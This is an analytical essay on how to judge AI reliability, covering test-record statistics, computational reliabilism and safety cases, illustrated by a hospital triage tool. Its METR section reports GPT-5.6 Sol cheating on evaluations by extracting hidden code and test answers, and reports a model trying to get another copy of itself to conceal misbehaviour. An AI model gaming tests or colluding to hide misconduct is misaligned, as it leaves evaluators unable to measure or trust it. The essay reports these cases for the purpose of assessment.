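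An outside study supports the same conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), this result rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 222 billion miles of human driving. The imbalance matters little for the overall result, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet, but it matters more when the researchers divide the 64 crashes between cities. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was too small to support much of a conclusion.

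For injuries, then, the statistical view has done better than Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo has driven well over the 161 million miles they estimated would be needed, and its advantage is far larger than the 20% they assumed, which makes it easier to detect. The main remaining doubts concern the comparison with human drivers. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. But researchers' estimates of unreported crashes would have to be very wrong to account for a gap of 82%.

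For deaths, Waymo seems about to meet the requirement of 275 million miles, having reached 271.3 million, but that requirement assumes that no deaths have occurred. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an article on Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Someone who thinks the Waymo car did nothing wrong may want to leave this crash out. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, as the human figures do, but either way researchers have to decide what a failure is before they can count anything.

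According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on deaths separately. The fleet added 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 8.8 billion miles in a little over 40 years.

Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove a car safe before selling rides in it, but Waymo collected its record by carrying passengers. Waymo uses a safety case, a written argument backed by several kinds of evidence, to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against the crash record. It does not claim to have proved its cars safe in advance by counting miles. The record also covers only ordinary streets. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the state suspended the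 company's driverless freeway trips after cars repeatedly entered restricted areas.

The software keeps changing too. Waymo approves each release separately, so the 271.3 million miles were driven by a succession of systems, and strictly speaking the latest one has a much shorter record. In a month, the fleet drives about 17 million miles and has about 11 crashes with injuries. A month of driving is therefore enough to notice if a new release triples the injury rate, but far too little to detect a change in the death rate.

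### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that some safety-critical software needs. Suppose a flight-control system is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

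The beta distribution also leads to this conclusion. Someone who initially treats all success rates as equally plausible, and then sees n successes in a row, should put the probability of another n successes at (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For the hospital's 100 emergencies, this is 101/201, or just over 50%. A longer clean record also gives about a 50% chance that the system will get through a period of the same length again. An airline that wants near certainty about the next billion hours would need a clean record many times longer than a billion hours.

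An engineer can get a better figure by starting from a more favourable opinion of the software. If she has good reason to think it contains no faults, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, a modest test will leave her very confident. But most of her confidence then comes from that reason, and the test results are merely consistent with it.

Supporters of the statistical view can accept Littlewood and Strigini's argument and keep most of their position, because very few AI systems have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours. A hospital that wants to rule out a miss rate above 1% needs 299 emergencies, which a large emergency department sees within weeks or months. The triage tool is therefore well within the limit that the argument places on what a test record can show.

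### When testers cannot agree on what counts as a success

Tests of the most capable AI models are a harder case for the view. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives models software tasks and records which ones they complete. It summarises the results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

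Some of METR's difficulties come from small samples. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026), only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long or longer, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable. Treating each task as one trial shows why. If a model completed all five, the bound would put its success rate on such tasks at 55% or more, barely above the 50% that defines the horizon. If it failed one, any rate above 34% would remain plausible. The statistical view has a clear and correct remedy for this problem, which is to write more long tasks, but this is expensive because people must also do the tasks to find out how long they take.

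A different problem came up in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

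METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) compares the situation to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

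The interval from 5 to 40 hours was calculated correctly, even though it contains neither 71 nor 270. A confidence interval estimates how much the result would change if the researchers drew another sample and marked its successes and failures in the same way. Because the calculation assumes the marking is correct, wrong marking puts the interval in the wrong place, and readers can't detect this from its width.

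More trials would not help testers decide how to count cheating either. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the testers discard the tasks it cheated on. Each figure has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, the margins shrink to about one point, but the three figures stay the same.

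Subjective logic can represent this kind of doubt. Ouattara and colleagues describe a variant in which the analyst fixes the uncertainty in advance, for cases where it depends on something other than the amount of evidence. If she sets it at 0.3, 98 successes give a belief of 0.7, and so do 9,800. A doubt about scoring should stay fixed in this way as successes accumulate, but the analyst has to choose the 0.3 herself, and no number of trials can determine the right value.

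The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose the supplier counted "see a doctor the same day" as correct advice for some of the 100 emergencies, but a physician would count five of those answers as misses. The miss rate would then be 5% instead of zero, and its upper bound would rise from 3% to about 10%, but the hospital couldn't tell this from the supplier's figures.

### Whether better trials are the answer

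Defenders of the statistical view can reply that doubts about scoring call for better trials. If a model can read the hidden tests, the testers should hide them properly. METR itself thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on its prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, both of which it can change. Once cheating is impossible, or the instructions leave no doubt about what is forbidden, the three ways of scoring give the same answer, and a count of successes measures what it is meant to measure.

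Testers can also measure errors in scoring. The hospital could ask its own physicians to re-mark 59 of the supplier's cases, chosen at random. If they found no mistakes, the zero-failure bound would put the supplier's marking error rate at no more than 5%. Adding this to the 3% from the original test gives a cautious upper limit of about 8% for the miss rate. This limit is disappointingly high, but the hospital could lower it by having more cases re-marked.

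This reply works well when there is a right answer that somebody failed to record. It works less well when competent people disagree about the right answer, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues' physician often did with the triage benchmark. Another thousand cases would show how often physicians disagree with the benchmark, but not which of them is right. The hospital could run an even better trial by following the patients, but someone would still have to make a medical judgement about whether a patient who waited a day and recovered was a miss.

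METR's own conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol also drew on more than the trials. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Trends and benchmark scores are test results too, but they can't simply be added to METR's count, because METR had to judge how relevant they were and the zero-failure formula has no term for that judgement.

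The most serious difficulty is with the claim that trials bound the failure rate whatever is inside the system. If METR closes every loophole it knows of and the next model shows far less cheating, the model may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. The record of detected cheating would look the same either way. METR says that it could become more worried about a model whose misbehaviour largely disappeared, and that ruling out concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Concealment is unlikely in a triage tool that only sorts intake notes, but it is a more serious worry for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

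## The view that several kinds of indicator are needed

METR could not determine how far to trust GPT-5.6 Sol by counting successes, so it also looked at evidence from outside its own trials. The adviser who told the hospital to look for a different kind of evidence would have expected this, because on this view a test record of any length leaves some questions open, such as whether the tool's criteria for an emergency match a physician's, or whether anyone outside the company has tried to prove the tool wrong. The philosopher Juan Durán and several co-authors have developed the view most fully, in a theory they call *computational reliabilism*.

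### From a good espresso machine to a reliable algorithm

The theory began as an answer to scepticism about computers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check every operation behind a large simulation or a neural network's answer. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would have good grounds to believe what simulations and neural networks produce.

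In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) avoid this conclusion by borrowing from Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*. Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He later illustrated the value of such a process with espresso: a good cup tastes the same whether it came from a reliable machine or from a bad one by luck, but only the reliable machine's owner can expect another good cup tomorrow. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they can follow the computation.

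Goldman did not ask the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek say that a researcher who relies on a checking procedure must have reasons to think that the procedure works. She need not survey the computation itself. For example, a simulation that starts from random positions is worthless if its random-number generator produces a pattern. Each process therefore depends on another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

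They name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation checks its results against measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of linked populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
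- The history of which techniques have worked and failed before.
- Expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. They rank verification and validation higher because these rest on mathematics. But the order can change. Climate scientists have too little data to validate many of their simulations, so they rely more on expertise.

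### Three types of indicator

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using diverse reliability indicators, which Durán sorts into three types.

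| Type of indicator | What it covers | What the hospital could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, validation, tolerance of new conditions | How many emergencies did the tool miss, and at which hospitals? |
| Computer-based scientific practice | How the algorithm puts a field's concepts, theories and expertise into practice | Does "emergency" in the training data mean what an emergency physician means by it? |
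| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, trials, acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public | Has anyone with no stake in the sale tried to prove the tool wrong? |

Durán uses "social construction" to mean that communities decide which errors are tolerable and how much evidence they require before they accept a result, not that reliability is a fiction.

All four older sources except expert knowledge fall under technical performance in the new scheme. An evaluator who had checked a model's code, compared it with other models and looked up the history of its methods would have had three sources of reliability in 2018 but only one type of indicator now. How varied the evidence looks therefore depends on the categories used, and Durán does not claim that his are complete.

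He holds that each indicator gives some degree of evidence for reliability. Reliability is a tendency, so a good validation result makes it more credible without guaranteeing it, and a validation method that suits one algorithm may be useless for another. No single type of indicator is enough, because an algorithm can do well on one type and still have a fault that only another would expose.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the example closest to the hospital's tool, a system for predicting how dangerous pneumonia will be for a patient. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. But physicians expect such a prediction to compare patients who receive the same care, and the system had learned from patients whose care differed with their medical background. If asthma patients did well because doctors treated them more intensively, a hospital that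 sent them home on the system's advice would withdraw the treatment that had kept them safe. Data from another 10,000 patients in the same records would have confirmed the low rating without revealing this problem.

Durán says that indicators "confer" reliability, but only some of them make an algorithm more reliable. Careful coding does, whereas a favourable debate about a finished algorithm doesn't change its outputs and only gives people a reason to believe that it is reliable. A hospital buying an algorithm mostly has to judge its reliability rather than improve it, so for the hospital all these indicators are evidence.

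### The face classifier that passed its checks

Wu and Zhang's network for sorting faces into criminal and non-criminal is Durán's main example of strong evidence of a single type. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who were wanted or convicted. The network scored 0.954, which means that if one photograph were picked at random from each group, the network would rate the "criminal" one as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, which is a slightly different measure.

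Wu and Zhang were right to worry that the network had merely memorised its examples, so they tested it with shuffled labels. Its accuracy fell to chance level, which showed that the first result reflected a real difference between the two sets of photographs. They also tried to allow for lighting, camera angle and clothing, but none of these checks could show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

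In 2017 they published a response to their critics, after retraining every layer of the network and changing its architecture. The accuracy stayed about the same. They had answered doubts about the study with more evidence of the same type.

An indicator of the second type would have started with the labels. People were labelled "criminal" if the police were looking for them or a court had convicted them, which depends on what the law forbids and whom the police catch. Suppose that men with a certain look are no more likely than other men to carry something illegal, but the police search them twice as often. They will be convicted twice as often. A network that learns the look will do well on every test, because every test uses the same convictions as the correct answers. A criminologist could have pointed out this problem before anyone trained the network.

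Outside reviewers would also have asked, for example, whether the result held for photographs from other police forces and what a court should do with it. Durán and Pozzi observe that a judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their nose would violate due process, however accurate the network was.

A supporter of the statistical view could reply that Wu and Zhang only needed a better test. Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would have held for a larger and more diverse set of faces. If the network had picked up some quirk of the pictures, a test on new photographs would probably have exposed it. But if police elsewhere had the same habits, the network would have passed again.

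Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. The comparison also suggests a limit to his argument, because someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month could rely on Ptolemy. A hospital buying a triage tool is in a similar position, since it needs the tool to flag the right patients and doesn't need a theory of emergencies. For the hospital, a poor fit with medical knowledge matters mainly as a warning that the tool may fail on patients unlike those in the test. Durán partly allows for this. He calls algorithms with no connection to a field's knowledge "just a bunch of data analysis", but accepts that their results can be valuable if other evidence later ties them to that knowledge.

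### The drug proposal that survived a dispute

BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, searches scientific papers, biomedical data and industry data, and links diseases, genes and drugs in a network of known relationships. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. According to its network, other candidates only block a protein that helps the virus enter cells, while baricitinib also interrupts the signals that drive inflammation.

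These links gave the proposal a basis in medical knowledge, which Wu and Zhang's network lacked. Favalli and colleagues then objected that the signals baricitinib interrupts also help the body to fight viruses, so the drug could expose some patients, particularly those with weak immune systems, to herpes infections. Richardson's team largely agreed and advised caution for those patients. Durán reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) that later laboratory tests supported the proposal and that the drug proved highly effective at relieving symptoms.

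The dispute led to a limit on who should take the drug, which no accuracy figure would have provided. But the case is weaker evidence about BenevolentAI than Durán suggests. Trials of baricitinib test the drug rather than the algorithm that proposed it. Once they show that it works, doctors have good grounds to prescribe it even if the algorithm found it by luck, like the good cup from the bad espresso machine. One success is also a very short record. By the beta calculation used earlier for test records, someone who had seen only this proposal could be 95% sure that more than 22% of the system's proposals were good, but not that the share was any higher.

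A hospital also has to examine its triage tool as a whole before switching it on, because a nurse has only minutes to act on a flag. By contrast, researchers had months to argue about the proposal to use baricitinib before doctors prescribed it widely.

### A system that travelled badly

Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology to argue that reliability can be local. Every algorithm contains choices that its makers hardly notice, about what a term means, which treatments are normal or which data are worth recording. These choices may suit only the place where the makers work. In one of his examples, a programmer defines "health" by normal biological measurements, but a community that considers blood transfusion harmful will regard a member who has had one as unhealthy, even if those measurements are normal. Such choices would explain why Watson's recommendations often differed from those of clinicians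 in South Korea and Denmark.

The explanation is plausible, but the case does not establish it. Watson's disagreement with local clinicians doesn't show who was right, and its American record is also in doubt. Durán notes that reporters found many claims about Watson exaggerated. According to internal documents described in one of the articles he cites, from the news site STAT in 2018, Watson recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. Watson may have been reliable in one country and unreliable in others, or it may have been less reliable everywhere than its commercial success suggested. In the second case, hospitals that took its popularity as a good sign relied on a bad indicator of the third type.

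Either way, a famous hospital's endorsement of the triage tool is little evidence of how well it will work at another hospital until someone has compared the two hospitals' patients, notes and rules for who counts as an emergency.

### Judging the nurse and the tool together

Patients will depend on a nurse who uses the tool, and the two together may do better or worse than either alone. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Durán apply the theory to such pairs. A pair achieves *complementarity* on a set of cases if its error is smaller than the smaller of the two separate errors:

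L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

If the nurse alone misses six emergencies in 100, the tool misses four and the two together miss three, they have achieved it.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán count complementarity as one technical indicator among several, neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, though some researchers treat it as the goal of all human-AI work. It isn't necessary because a nurse who always follows a perfect tool is part of a reliable process, even though nobody can improve on the tool. It isn't sufficient because it only compares joint performance with how the nurse and the tool each do alone. If the nurse misses 45 emergencies in 100 and the tool misses 40, they achieve complementarity by missing 35 together, which no hospital should accept. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients.

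It is also hard to achieve. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI support often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In prediction tasks, which include triage, they did clearly worse on average than the better of the two. A hospital should therefore not assume that a nurse will catch the tool's mistakes without making others.

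One of their invented examples is a forensic examiner who compares voices with software. She and the software usually agree, so the pair is only slightly more accurate than the better of the two, and every extra check takes time and has to stand up in court. The laboratory is reliable mainly because it uses the software only on the kinds of recordings it was validated for, has colleagues review the work and keeps track of software versions. In another example, a mathematics student gets useful work out of an unreliable chatbot by testing its steps and checking them against his textbook. A classmate has only weak reason to accept the result, because nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics or endorsed its use.

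To decide whether a gain is worth having, they subtract the time or other resources it takes, multiplied by a rate that the institution must choose. In the example above, the nurse and the tool together miss one emergency fewer per 100 than the tool alone. If this takes five extra hours of the nurse's time, the hospital gains 0.2 emergencies per hour. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the hospital must still judge whether she could do more good elsewhere.

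### How much each indicator should count

Durán acknowledges that he has no complete answer to how much weight each indicator should carry, which indicators should take precedence, or what to do when they conflict.

Suppose the triage tool misses one of 473 emergencies in an outside test, which supports a miss rate of at most 1%. Physicians then find that it relies heavily on the patient's postcode, which makes no medical sense to them. Citing computational reliabilism, one hospital could buy the tool because of the test and another could reject it because of the postcode, whereas under the statistical view both would at least have the same upper limit on the miss rate.

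Durán replies that the weights depend on the context and on the aims of the people using the algorithm, so a general formula would be wrong. Climate science supports him, since demanding validation data that do not exist would be foolish. But the hospital still has to find its own weights. A later revision of the theory, discussed below, ties them to the stakes and to the person judging.

Durán and Pozzi warn of the "tyranny of the few" and advise having as many indicators, and as diverse, as possible. They do not say how good each one has to be, although they note elsewhere that an accuracy figure depends on all the assumptions of the method that produced it. Taken literally, their advice would let a supplier improve its case by adding a customer's praise, an industry award and a weak certificate to one good test. The advice makes sense only if a buyer first discards the indicators that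 would have looked the same for a bad tool.

Durán and Pozzi also say that the sources of indicators have the advantage of operating independently, so that validation, for example, does not depend on scientific debate. In his own account, however, Durán says that people must agree on whether a validation method suits an algorithm, and such agreement comes from debate. Indicators of different types can also share a source of error, such as a single test by the supplier. A later section uses probability theory to examine whether variety adds support even when the sources are independent.

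For now, the theory is more useful for finding reasons to doubt a system than for deciding when that doubt should end. Wu and Zhang's network fails because two types of evidence are missing, which is clear without exact weights. But a tool with some evidence of every type may still not have enough.

### When one error outweighs a good record

Humphreys raised a different objection in a 2020 talk. He argued that some errors are so bad that a single one should end people's confidence in an algorithm, even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán calls these *statistically insignificant but serious errors* and gives the example of facial recognition software that identifies suspects with an excellent record but then places one innocent person at the scene of a crime.

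His real example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity in a 16-bit space, where the largest possible value is 32,767. Engineers had reused that part of the software from Ariane 4, whose flights never produced a number that large. The software would have rated highly on a count of past successes until it failed.

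Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge and offers four replies, depending on the cause of the error.

If the error was a random fault, he calls it epistemic bad luck and would keep the good opinion of the algorithm. If the same grave error comes back when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic. This check is useful, but an error that does not come back can still be harmful. Suppose a chatbot misses a certain kind of heart attack in one run out of 20. A second run on the same notes will usually give the right answer, so the miss will look like bad luck. Yet among 1,000 such patients, the chatbot will miss about 50.

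If conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending trust rather than withdrawing it. Face recognition software that worked well before the pandemic can fail on people in masks. A border agency should stop using the software on masked travellers until someone extends it to cover them, but the agency has no new reason to doubt its performance on bare faces.

People who trusted the algorithm because of the wrong indicator must give up that indicator as soon as a better one is available. Someone who trusted Wu and Zhang's network because it measured facial features accurately should abandon that reason after learning what criminologists know about crime. Durán would treat Ariane 5 the same way, since nobody can rerun a launch.

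When an indicator is missing altogether, Durán relies on scrutiny by people. His example is NarxCare, an American system that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug shopper because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, which nobody had thought to check for. A physician who compared the flag with her medical history could have caught the mistake. Checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system, so Durán would reserve this scrutiny for critical cases such as an accusation of drug misuse.

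Most of these replies are about what to believe after a grave error has happened. The hospital would like to know what to believe before one happens. The advice about changed conditions helps most with that, because a buyer can ask the supplier for a list of conditions in which the tool has not been tested. In the Ariane case, the relevant change was that the rocket was faster, and the engineers knew this before the launch.

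Durán also points out that every algorithm makes mistakes and some will be grave, so a rule that one grave mistake ends all trust would leave nothing to rely on. It would also rule out trusting any experienced triage nurse. He is right, but he now grants in his answer that reliability may depend on the quality of outputs as well as their quantity, while his definition requires only that they be true most of the time. One tool might miss one emergency in 100, with all the missed cases being broken wrists, while another misses one in 200, all of them heart attacks. The second is more reliable by his definition, but no emergency department would choose it.

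### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Defenders of *transparency* think that the theory relies on the wrong kind of evidence. They hold that people are justified in believing an output when they can see how the algorithm arrived at it and have reason to think that it did work that way. Since nobody can follow a large network step by step, they use tools that summarise its behaviour. One of these, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can show that sneezing and a headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

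The paper that introduced LIME in 2016 contains a good argument for examining how a model reaches its predictions. It describes a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Such a classifier can pass a test if the wolves in the test pictures stand in snow. An explanation that highlights the snow reveals the fault from one picture, without a larger test or a debate among experts.

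Durán and Pozzi raise two objections. The first is that an explanation can be accurate and still leave open whether the output is right. Someone may learn that a system called a mole cancerous because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide, without learning whether it is cancerous. The second is that the tool that explains the algorithm may itself be wrong or biased, so it needs another tool to check it, and so on in a regress. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a result showing that some widely used explanation methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves.

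The regress is a weak argument for preferring computational reliabilism, because that theory faces a regress too. Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting each checking procedure but do not say where the chain of reasons ends. Durán also concedes in a footnote that an explanation tool could have shown that Wu and Zhang's network ignored everything relevant to criminality. In that case, examining the network's workings would have exposed the same fault as asking a criminologist.

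According to Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues in *Challenges for computational reliabilism* that a system's internal properties matter to whether people should believe it, and that failures are hard to diagnose from outside. They reply that computational reliabilism never excluded internal evidence, which can be one optional indicator among others, and that monitoring, rules for passing on difficult cases and control of updates can make failures detectable.

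The reply answers only part of the objection. Monitoring would show the hospital that the tool had missed three heart attacks in a month, but not whether the cause was the training data, a recent update or a new way of writing intake notes. Each cause needs a different response. Nobody can repair the tool without knowing the cause, although the hospital can still switch it off. Internal evidence is also needed for a model that may be concealing misbehaviour, a possibility METR raised about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors.

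Oh combines the two positions by applying Durán's indicators to explanation tools. An explanation that reproduces a network imperfectly can still be useful if researchers have validated the method for the task, compared its results with the knowledge of their field and tested the hypotheses it suggests. This is a sensible way to use LIME on the triage tool, if the supplier allows it. Oh's defence covers only models that are open to inspection, and the hospital has so far received two figures from a brochure.

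## The view that evidence must remove stated doubts

A hospital that collects every type of indicator still doesn't know when it has enough. The adviser who told it to write down its specific doubts and get an answer to each considers the evidence sufficient when no serious doubt about the tool remains unanswered. This rule comes from safety engineering, where the makers of reactors and aircraft have to present a *safety case*, the kind of written argument Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software.

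### Claim, argument and evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also includes the conditions of use, because nobody can check a claim that a system is safe without knowing where and for whom.

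For the triage tool, the claim might be that when nurses in this department use it on adults' intake notes, alongside their own judgement, it misses no more than 3% of emergencies and raises few enough false alarms that nurses keep responding to them. The supplier's brochure contains some evidence for this, that the tool missed none of 100 emergencies, but no argument. An argument would have to explain why the result on those 100 emergencies is relevant to the hospital's own patients. Writing that explanation down lets other people see where it might be wrong.

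### Removing doubts one at a time

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method called *eliminative argumentation*, in which confidence grows as people remove reasons for doubt. One of their examples is a light switch. Someone who has seen the light come on 50 times expects it to come on again. Someone else may have seen it come on only once, but she has ruled out the main ways it could fail by checking the bulb, the power supply and the wiring.

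A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A neighbouring hospital's report that the tool keeps missing heart attacks is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that the supplier tested the tool only on textbook cases is an undercutting defeater, because the tool may still be excellent. Better evidence can remove the doubt about testing, but if the neighbouring hospital's report is true, the tool or the way nurses use it has to change.

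Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed a measure of progress, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. They write confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. The measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, so a doubt about heart attacks counts the same as a doubt about the user manual. It also favours short lists of doubts. An author who thinks of three doubts and answers them all scores 3|3, while one who thinks of 20 and answers 15 scores 15|20, although the second has probably examined the system more thoroughly.

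In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want arguments to be mostly deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the statements supporting it are true. Any doubt about the claim then has to concern a particular statement or its evidence, which makes the doubt easier to find and investigate. They consider a belief justified when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that people have searched systematically for defeaters and none remains that would overturn the conclusion.

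*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim. The case is complete only when the assessors have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a *residual doubt*. For example, the hospital can't rule out that the tool will fail on patients with a new infectious disease. It might accept that doubt and instruct nurses to stop relying on the tool if such a disease appears.

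### Five doubts about the triage tool

The supplier's 94% accuracy figure removes no serious doubt by itself. If 20 in every 1,000 arrivals are emergencies, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The result on the 100 emergencies is more useful, but it resolves only one of the hospital's five main doubts.

| Doubt | Effect of the supplier's figures | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
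| The tool caught all 100 emergencies by luck | Removed for any miss rate above 3%, if the cases were independent | Nothing more needed |
| The 100 emergencies were easier than the hospital's own | None | A test on the hospital's own patients |
| The supplier marked answers as correct that a physician would call misses | None | Marking by the hospital's physicians |
| The version on sale differs from the version tested | None | A test of the version on sale |
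| Nurses will start ignoring the flags because so many are false | None, because the supplier hasn't said how many patients took part | A supervised trial in the department |

In Goodenough's notation, the hospital's confidence is 1|5. If the supplier tested another 900 emergencies of the same sort without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall from 3% to 0.3%, but the hospital's confidence would stay at 1|5. Someone who holds the statistical view would call this a large improvement in the evidence, while someone who wants stated doubts answered would say the supplier had answered the same question ten times more precisely.

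The hospital can do better with a much smaller test. It could test the version on sale using the notes from its last 100 emergencies and ask its own physicians to mark the answers. A clean result would remove the second, third and fourth doubts. If the hospital included the other patients who arrived in the same weeks, it would also learn how many false alarms to expect. The last doubt needs a trial in the department, because the hospital still wouldn't know what nurses do after a week of false alarms.

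The test might also turn up a rebutting defeater. ChatGPT Health missed a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers. If the triage tool did equally badly and such attacks made up 5% of emergencies, the missed attacks alone would give it a miss rate of about 4.4%, above the 3% limit. Instead of rejecting the tool, the hospital could change the conditions of use so that a nurse assesses every patient with breathing trouble without consulting it, and then claim only that the tool is safe for everyone else.

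### What a single trust score hides

A committee comparing 20 products would probably rather have one number for each than 20 lists of doubts. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical industries, has worked on a method for producing such a number. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in four steps. Analysts arrange the attributes of a trustworthy system in a tree, choose a measure for each one, convert every measure to a scale from 0 (the property is totally absent) to 1 (the system completely satisfies the criterion), and combine the results. The most common way to combine them is a weighted sum, which gives larger weights to attributes that matter more to the stakeholders.

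Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, list the programme's six main attributes: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Suppose a supplier reports 0.9 for data quality, dependability and robustness, and nothing for the other three. With equal weights, the overall score depends on what the analyst does about the gaps:

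- If the missing attributes count as 0, the average is 0.45.
- If they count as 1, it is 0.95.
- If the analyst ignores them, it is 0.9.

The same evidence can therefore make the tool look poor, excellent or good. In general, if a supplier reports k of n equally weighted attributes and their average is m, the true overall average lies between km/n and (km + n − k)/n. That range is (n − k)/n wide, which is the share of attributes left unreported. Here the width is 0.5, and it would stay 0.5 even if the supplier raised all three reported scores to 1.

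None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting a missing attribute as 0 treats an unreported property as one the tool lacks. Ignoring the gaps assumes that the missing attributes would also average 0.9, which is optimistic when the supplier has chosen what to report. An analyst could instead publish the range from 0.45 to 0.95, or use subjective logic, which separates a lack of evidence from bad results. Either would show the uncertainty more clearly than a single score, but would be less useful to a committee that wanted a quick ranking.

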